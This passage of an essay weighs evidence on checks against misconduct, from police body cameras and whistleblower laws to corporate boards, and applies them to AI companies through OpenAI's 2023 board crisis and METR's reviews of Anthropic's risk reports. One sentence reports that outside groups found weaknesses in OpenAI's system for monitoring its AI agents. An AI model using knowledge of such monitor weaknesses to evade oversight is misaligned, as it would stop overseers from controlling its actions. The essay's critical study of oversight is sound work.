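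Complaints against officers in Rialto fell from 0.7 per 1,000 contacts with the public before the camera trial to 0.07 during it, but CrimeSolutions found no significant difference in complaints between shifts with and without cameras. Perhaps wearing a camera on some shifts changed how officers behaved on all of them, or something else changed in the city that year.

Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) ran a much larger trial, with 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, reported in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*. The effects on force and complaints were very small and not statistically significant. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *DC Government Study Finds Body-Worn Cameras Have No Effect*, the trial could have missed an effect because cameras may also have influenced nearby officers who weren't wearing them, and because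 the researchers could count only the force that officers reported.

Results elsewhere vary. CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras* rates an Australian program as having negative effects on both force and complaints. In 2020 Cynthia Lum and colleagues reviewed 30 studies and found no consistent effect on force, though complaints tended to fall.

One reason for the variation may be that officers often control the camera. In 2016 Ariel and colleagues reported that across ten trials, use of force fell by 37% where officers followed the rules on recording and rose by 71% where they chose when to record. The researchers did not randomly assign officers to follow the rules, so those who followed them may have differed in other ways.

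A camera should deter an officer only from acts that she expects a viewer to condemn. An officer who thinks a suspect deserves a punch may throw it on camera. Planting evidence works only if nobody sees it, so a camera should deter it, provided that someone honest watches the footage. Zachary Wester, the Florida deputy who planted drugs during traffic stops, wore a camera. His scheme was exposed after a prosecutor, Christina Pumphrey, noticed that his footage didn't match his reports.

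In 2017 a Baltimore officer, Richard Pinheiro, put a bag of drugs in a can, walked away, switched on his camera and went back to "find" it. He didn't realize that the camera saved the 30 seconds before he pressed the button. He said he had found the drugs earlier and was re-creating the discovery. A judge convicted him of fabricating evidence. If his story was true, he resembles the officers described by the Mollen Commission who lied about how they had discovered real crimes.

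### Recorded interviews

In 2014, Saul Kassin and colleagues tested whether video recording changes how police question suspects. They had 61 police investigators inspect the scene of a staged theft and then question a suspect. Half the suspects had committed the theft and half hadn't. The researchers filmed every interrogation but told only half the investigators. Those who knew about the camera made less use of "minimization", in which an interrogator plays down the crime so that confessing seems harmless. They were also better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones, which the researchers hadn't predicted.

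This is encouraging, because interrogators usually press suspects they believe guilty, and the camera made them press less. But the investigators knew the crime was staged, and a detective who believes she is questioning a real murderer has more reason to press. She can also record only the final confession. In the Central Park jogger case of 1989, New York prosecutors filmed teenagers confessing to a rape after hours of unrecorded questioning. Courts convicted four of them, along with a fifth teenager who had made no filmed confession, and all five were innocent.

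### Reminders and pledges

Some popular ideas for encouraging honesty have done poorly in large tests. In a 2008 experiment, students who had recalled the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved an average of 1.45 fewer puzzles than students who had recalled ten books, which suggested that the reminder had reduced cheating. Bruno Verschuere and collaborators later repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories. In their main analysis of 4,674 people, those who had recalled the commandments claimed an average of 0.11 more puzzles, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

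Signing a form at the top, before filling it in, was supposed to work the same way. The paper that reported this effect has been retracted, and other researchers found fabrication in its data on 13,488 car insurance policies. A year before the retraction, the original researchers and two colleagues had reported six failed attempts to reproduce the effect, with nearly 5,800 people in all.

Pledges with more specific wording seem to work better. In 2025, Janis Zickfeld and colleagues published a test of 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people playing a tax game for money. Ten of the oaths increased the share of tax people paid by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Experts had trouble predicting which oaths would work.

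The players in the tax game could not advance a cause by cheating. Courts are a harder test, since every officer who lies in court has just sworn to tell the truth. The oath may deter some officers, but it didn't deter the ones in the Mollen Commission's report.

### Training

Procedural justice training teaches officers to listen to people, explain decisions and treat everyone with respect. Chicago trained 8,480 officers at different times, which let George Wood, Tom Tyler and Andrew Papachristos compare trained officers with those not yet trained. In 2020 they reported that training had cut complaints by 10% and uses of force by 6.4% over two years.

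A statistical problem had inflated these figures. The three researchers and two econometricians reanalyzed the data the following year with a better method. They found only suggestive evidence that the training reduced force, and no statistically significant reduction in complaints.

Another Chicago program taught officers to consider different explanations for what they were seeing before acting, so it seems more relevant to officers who are sure of themselves. Oeindrila Dube, Sandy Jo MacArthur and Anuj Shah randomly assigned 2,070 officers to take the course or not. Trained officers used nonlethal force about 23% less and made fewer discretionary arrests, without becoming less active.

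This kind of training might help the detective with the pistol if it led her to ask who else could have committed the murder, but it wouldn't if she was right about the suspect and wrong only about what that entitled her to do.

### Colleagues who step in

In 2016, New Orleans began teaching its police officers to stop each other's misconduct, and hundreds of American departments have since adopted similar courses. No randomized trial seems to have measured whether trained officers intervene.

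Colleagues also appear to influence misconduct. Edika Quispe-Torreblanca and Neil Stewart followed staff of London's Metropolitan Police as they moved between groups. A 10% increase in misconduct among someone's colleagues led to an 8% increase in their own later misconduct. Better-behaved colleagues should therefore help reduce it, and Loyens's detectives did drop some ideas because a colleague would have disapproved.

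A rule that tells officers to intervene in a colleague's misconduct isn't enough to ensure that they do. Minneapolis had such a rule in 2020, when Derek Chauvin knelt on George Floyd's neck. Thomas Lane, who was in his first week on patrol, asked twice whether they should roll Floyd onto his side. Chauvin refused, and Lane didn't insist. A colleague can stop someone who thinks he is right, but a junior colleague may need permission to do more than ask.

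### Federal oversight of police departments

A consent decree is a court-supervised agreement in which a police department promises the US Justice Department that it will make specific reforms. Zachary Powell and colleagues studied 23 departments and found that civil rights lawsuits fell by 23% to 36%. Li Sian Goh found about 29% fewer killings by police under decrees with a court-appointed monitor.

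Neither study could assign decrees at random. The Justice Department usually steps in after a police department has done unusually badly, so some improvement would probably have followed without a decree.

Outside pressure can also make officers do less police work. Officers who think outsiders are punishing good policing can't easily defy a court, but they can make fewer stops. Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer found that federal investigations usually reduced crime, but in the five cities where the investigation followed a notorious incident, they estimated almost 900 additional murders over two years. In Chicago, contacts between police and the public fell by almost 90% in the month after the investigation was announced.

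### Whistleblowers and independent directors

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies to find out who had exposed them. Employees exposed 17%, auditors 10%, and the SEC 7%. Most of the employees whose names became public said their employer had fired them, forced them out or changed their job.

Financial rewards for whistleblowers seem to help. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% elsewhere. A 2010 American law rewards people who report securities fraud. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee later estimated that it reduced accounting fraud by 12% to 22% in companies that earlier reward laws had not covered.

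Whistleblowing should work even on people who think they are right, because the whistleblower doesn't have to persuade them. But it needs at least one insider who disagrees with them. Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, who reported Theranos, could see that its machines didn't work. If everyone in a group thinks the cause excuses a lie, nobody may want to report it.

The evidence on independent directors is weaker. Mark Beasley compared 75 companies that had committed accounting fraud with 75 similar ones that hadn't. Outsiders held 50% of board seats at the fraudulent companies and 65% at the others. Anup Agrawal and Sahiba Chadha compared 159 companies that had corrected their accounts with 159 others and found no link between corrections and board independence. But companies were less likely to have corrected their accounts if an independent director with financial expertise sat on the board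 or its audit committee, so competence may matter more than independence. Enron's board, most of whose members were outsiders, set aside the company's code of ethics so that its finance chief could run partnerships that traded with the company.

### Which checks on AI companies are in use

None of the checks on AI companies has been tested in a trial like the ones in Gujarat or Washington, though real disputes have tested some of them.

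| Check | In use | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| California's AI whistleblower law | Since January 2026 | No known case |
| EU whistleblower protection for AI | Since August 2026 | No known case |
| A board with a public mission | OpenAI's board fired its chief executive in 2023 | He returned within five days |
| Outside evaluation | METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025 | METR found problems, but Anthropic withheld much of the evidence |

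California's SB 53 protects employees who report that an AI developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the developer has broken the law's safety rules. Companies may not retaliate or use contracts to prevent such reports. The largest must also let staff report anonymously within the company.

The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, and only if they report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It would not have protected Jacob Coxon's posts on X. It also doesn't pay rewards, the feature of whistleblower laws with the best evidence behind it.

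The EU's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. The directive protects a wider range of workers, including contractors, and in some circumstances people who go public, such as when the danger is imminent. Both laws should make it safer for a worried employee to speak up, but they can't help much if she thinks reporting would hurt her company and let a more careless one win.

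### OpenAI's board

In November 2023 OpenAI had a board designed to put its mission above profit. A nonprofit controlled the company, its directors owed their duty to humanity rather than to investors, and Microsoft had no vote despite having committed about $13 billion. On November 17 the directors fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, later testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. The directors published none of it. Helen Toner, one of the four who voted to remove Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

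Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind, threatened to move to Microsoft. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him, including Toner and Sutskever, left the board. A law firm that OpenAI later hired to review the events concluded that the directors had been entitled to fire Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

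The directors had the legal power to stop Altman, but not enough support to use it. Employees accused them of saying that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission", so people on both sides could believe they were defending the mission. The employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. If the directors had published their evidence on the first day, staff could at least have weighed it against the share sale.

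Anthropic has a body with a similar purpose, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose a majority of the company's directors. The trust could also request an outside review of Anthropic's risk report but hadn't by August 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Nobody outside the company knows whether the trust would oppose Anthropic's leaders in a crisis.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

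No other outsider is known to have examined Anthropic's safety claims as closely as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In May, METR (2026) criticized the company's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence from elsewhere.

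Its most important criticism concerned the August report. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated the company's progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI was contributing much. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

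METR had also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from other figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

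Since 1.97 is less than 2, the public sentence may have been literally true. It still fails the stricter test, because readers would feel misled if they learned everything the writer knew. This doesn't show noble cause corruption, because nobody has shown why Anthropic chose those words. Even a commercial motive could have led it to play progress up or down, since rapid progress attracts investors and alarms regulators.

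The same day, METR published its own estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising. With that much uncertainty, a company can honestly place itself on either side of a twofold threshold, which makes an outside opinion more useful.

Anthropic had already written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thought the company had already met it. On November 10 Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. METR's work may have contributed to the amendment, though Anthropic didn't say so.

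Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. A company might give this reason whether it was worried about a dangerous race or protecting its lead. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

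Anthropic further limited METR's access midway through by dropping a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also disclosed that a team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague had checked that person's work.

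Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself entirely if it had to be as independent as a financial auditor. The objection is serious because people who share Anthropic's fears may also share its idea of what those fears excuse. But these ties didn't stop METR from publishing conclusions that embarrassed Anthropic.

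It also has some value for reviewers to be able to tell readers that something has been withheld. An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was written under terms that let Anthropic veto publication altogether, though Anthropic redacted nothing. By November, METR could at least tell readers when its findings depended on redacted evidence.

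Outside evaluation can also lead a company to fix its safeguards. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found some. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use, but METR hasn't verified this.

METR's arrangement has one of the three main safeguards of the reformed audits in Gujarat. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of the company's models for the work. But Anthropic chose its evaluator, and no second team rechecks the results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, so it could let one of them recheck METR's conclusions against the unredacted evidence. For random assignment, a regulator or an industry body would need to choose the evaluator,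 and Anthropic would have to give up the right to end the arrangement.
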